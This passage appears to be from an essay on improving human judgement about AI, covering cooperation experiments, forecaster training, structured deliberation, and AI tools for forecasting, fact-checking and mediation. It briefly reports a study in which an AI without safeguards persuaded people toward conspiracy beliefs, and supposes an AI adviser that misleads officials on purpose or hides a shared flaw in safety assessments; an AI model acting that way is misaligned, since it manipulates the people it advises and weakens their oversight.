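The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began by cooperating at similar rates. Cooperation then became almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The gap grew out of small differences in how consistently players responded to a partner who had cooperated. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, the difference between the groups disappeared. The more intelligent players apparently cooperated more because they were better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them and at sticking to it, not because they were kinder.

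In a follow-up study, *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), the same researchers had more able and less able players play together. The less able players earned more than they had when playing only each other, and their gain was larger than the more able players' loss. A minority of more able people might therefore improve a group's cooperation, but the more able players also became less forgiving when their partners made more mistakes.

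AI companies deal with each other repeatedly, for example when they agree on safety tests, and more able leaders might keep such agreements better. But if a company expects that building the first powerful system will give it a permanent lead, it expects no later round in which a rival could punish it for breaking an agreement. In the experiment, intelligence brought no benefit when future rounds became less likely. Players also saw after every round exactly what their partner had done, whereas a company can't easily see whether a rival has secretly started a training run. Inspections would help solve that problem even if nobody became more intelligent.

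### Training people to forecast

People can also improve their judgement without becoming more intelligent. The best-tested method comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that competed in forecasting tournaments for American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as a government falling by a certain date. The researchers gave some of them, chosen at random, less than an hour of training, which included looking for base rates and averaging different estimates.

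They scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) report that training improved scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. For an event that happens, a forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A 10% improvement gives

0.16 × 0.9 = 0.144,

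which is the score for a forecast of 62%. This is a small gain, but a cheap one. Teams did better still. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone in the first year, equivalent to a forecast of about 65% in the same example.

The benefit of training lasted through each tournament season, which ran for most of a year, but the tournaments did not test whether it would last several years without a refresher. Cognitive ability also helped, separately from training. The project's superforecasters scored higher than about 80% of the population on intelligence tests, so they were mostly not geniuses.

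The questions were about real events, but the forecasters did not make policy. Few studies have tested whether better forecasts lead to better decisions. The British government has run its own internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, since 2020, but there is no published trial of its effect on policy. Forecasters also learn from frequent feedback, which they can't get on questions about disasters that have never happened. As the surveys of AI progress showed, even superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve.

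### Structured deliberation

In structured deliberation, organisers bring together a varied group of people, give them balanced information and have moderators keep the discussion fair. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues invited 523 American voters to spend a weekend discussing five political issues, and surveyed a comparison group who stayed at home. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. For example, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34%. A year later, the participants voted differently from the comparison group, a difference the researchers attribute to greater interest in politics.

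Deliberation has been used in real policymaking more than any other method discussed here. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 members of the public, recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and 66% of voters approved the necessary constitutional change the next year. We can't tell how many would have voted for it without the assembly. It's also hard to say whether deliberation improved people's judgement, because political questions rarely have an agreed right answer. A large change of opinion could come from better information or from wanting to get along with the other participants.

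Deliberation about AI risk has changed few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week discussion between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Participants came to understand each other's reasons, but many of their disagreements were about events decades away, so evidence available within eight weeks could not settle them.

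### AI tools for judgement

AI can help people forecast more accurately. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had 991 people answer forecasting questions with help from an AI system. Those who used one of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those who used an older model that gave no predictions, at least twice the gain from training. However, the researchers had designed one of the two advanced assistants to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and it helped almost as much as the other. Its users may have ignored the bad advice, or the benefit may have come mostly from background information. The study was too short to show whether people forecast better on their own afterwards, and it did not involve policymakers.

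AI systems are also becoming good forecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best system in its ForecastBench test had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that AI would match them around the end of 2026.

The most encouraging result for fact-checking comes from an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. A short conversation with an AI that answered their particular arguments reduced their belief by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But in a 2026 study, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues found that an AI without its usual safeguards could strengthen such beliefs about as much as it could weaken them. Telling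 the AI to use only accurate information greatly reduced the harm.

People already use AI for fact-checking on a large scale. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) examined about 1.7 million requests to the AI systems Grok and Perplexity on the social network X. In a sample that professional fact-checkers had also rated, the systems agreed with the professionals a little over half the time, not far below the 64% rate at which the professionals agreed with each other. Still, users who treated the systems' verdicts as final would often have been misled.

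AI can also mediate disagreements. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind built a system that reads people's written opinions, drafts a statement the group might accept, and revises it in response to their criticism. British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups ended up less divided. Andrew Konya and colleagues (2025) used related methods with about 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders during the war in Gaza. At least 84% of participants on each side supported the resulting joint statements, which included demands to world leaders. However, these participants already worked for peace and had no power to make policy. In both studies, groups could also have agreed on statements that were wrong.

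### Does relying on AI defeat the purpose?

If people use AI to improve their judgement, they may lose the judgement they need to control it. The trials on learning and AI use partly support this objection, because students who copied a chatbot's answers learned less. But some tools create less dependence than others. The people who became less convinced of a conspiracy theory after using AI stayed that way for two months without further help. An AI mediator leaves its users to form their own opinions and vote on the result. An assistant that supplies a number for every forecast is riskier, because its users can stop thinking about the question.

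Dependence can reduce accuracy even before anyone loses a skill. Suppose that an official's estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 10, and an AI's have one of 8. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has an error of

√(10² + 8²) / 2 = 6.4,

which is better than either alone. If the official sees the AI's answer first and makes similar mistakes, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the error of the average rises to

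√(10² + 8² + 2 × 0.8 × 10 × 8) / 2 = 8.5,

which is worse than the AI alone. Officials should therefore write down their own estimates before they see the AI's. This costs a few minutes, keeps their mistakes more independent and gives them regular practice.

This remedy works less well as AI improves. If the AI's error fell to 3, averaging its answer equally with the official's independent estimate would give an error of 5.2, so the official would do better to accept the AI's answer. People would then need their own judgement mainly to guard against an AI that was wrong in a way they had not anticipated, or that misled them on purpose. Their judgement would matter most when assessing whether an AI system is safe, because an AI adviser might share the flaw it was supposed to find. Advice from a different company's system would help only if the two systems did not fail in the same way.

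A government could test how serious the problem is before it relies on such tools. It could randomly assign some of its analysts an AI assistant for six months, then have all of them forecast the effects of new policies without one. If those who had used the assistant did worse than the others, the tool would have made them more dependent, however good their forecasts had been while they used it.
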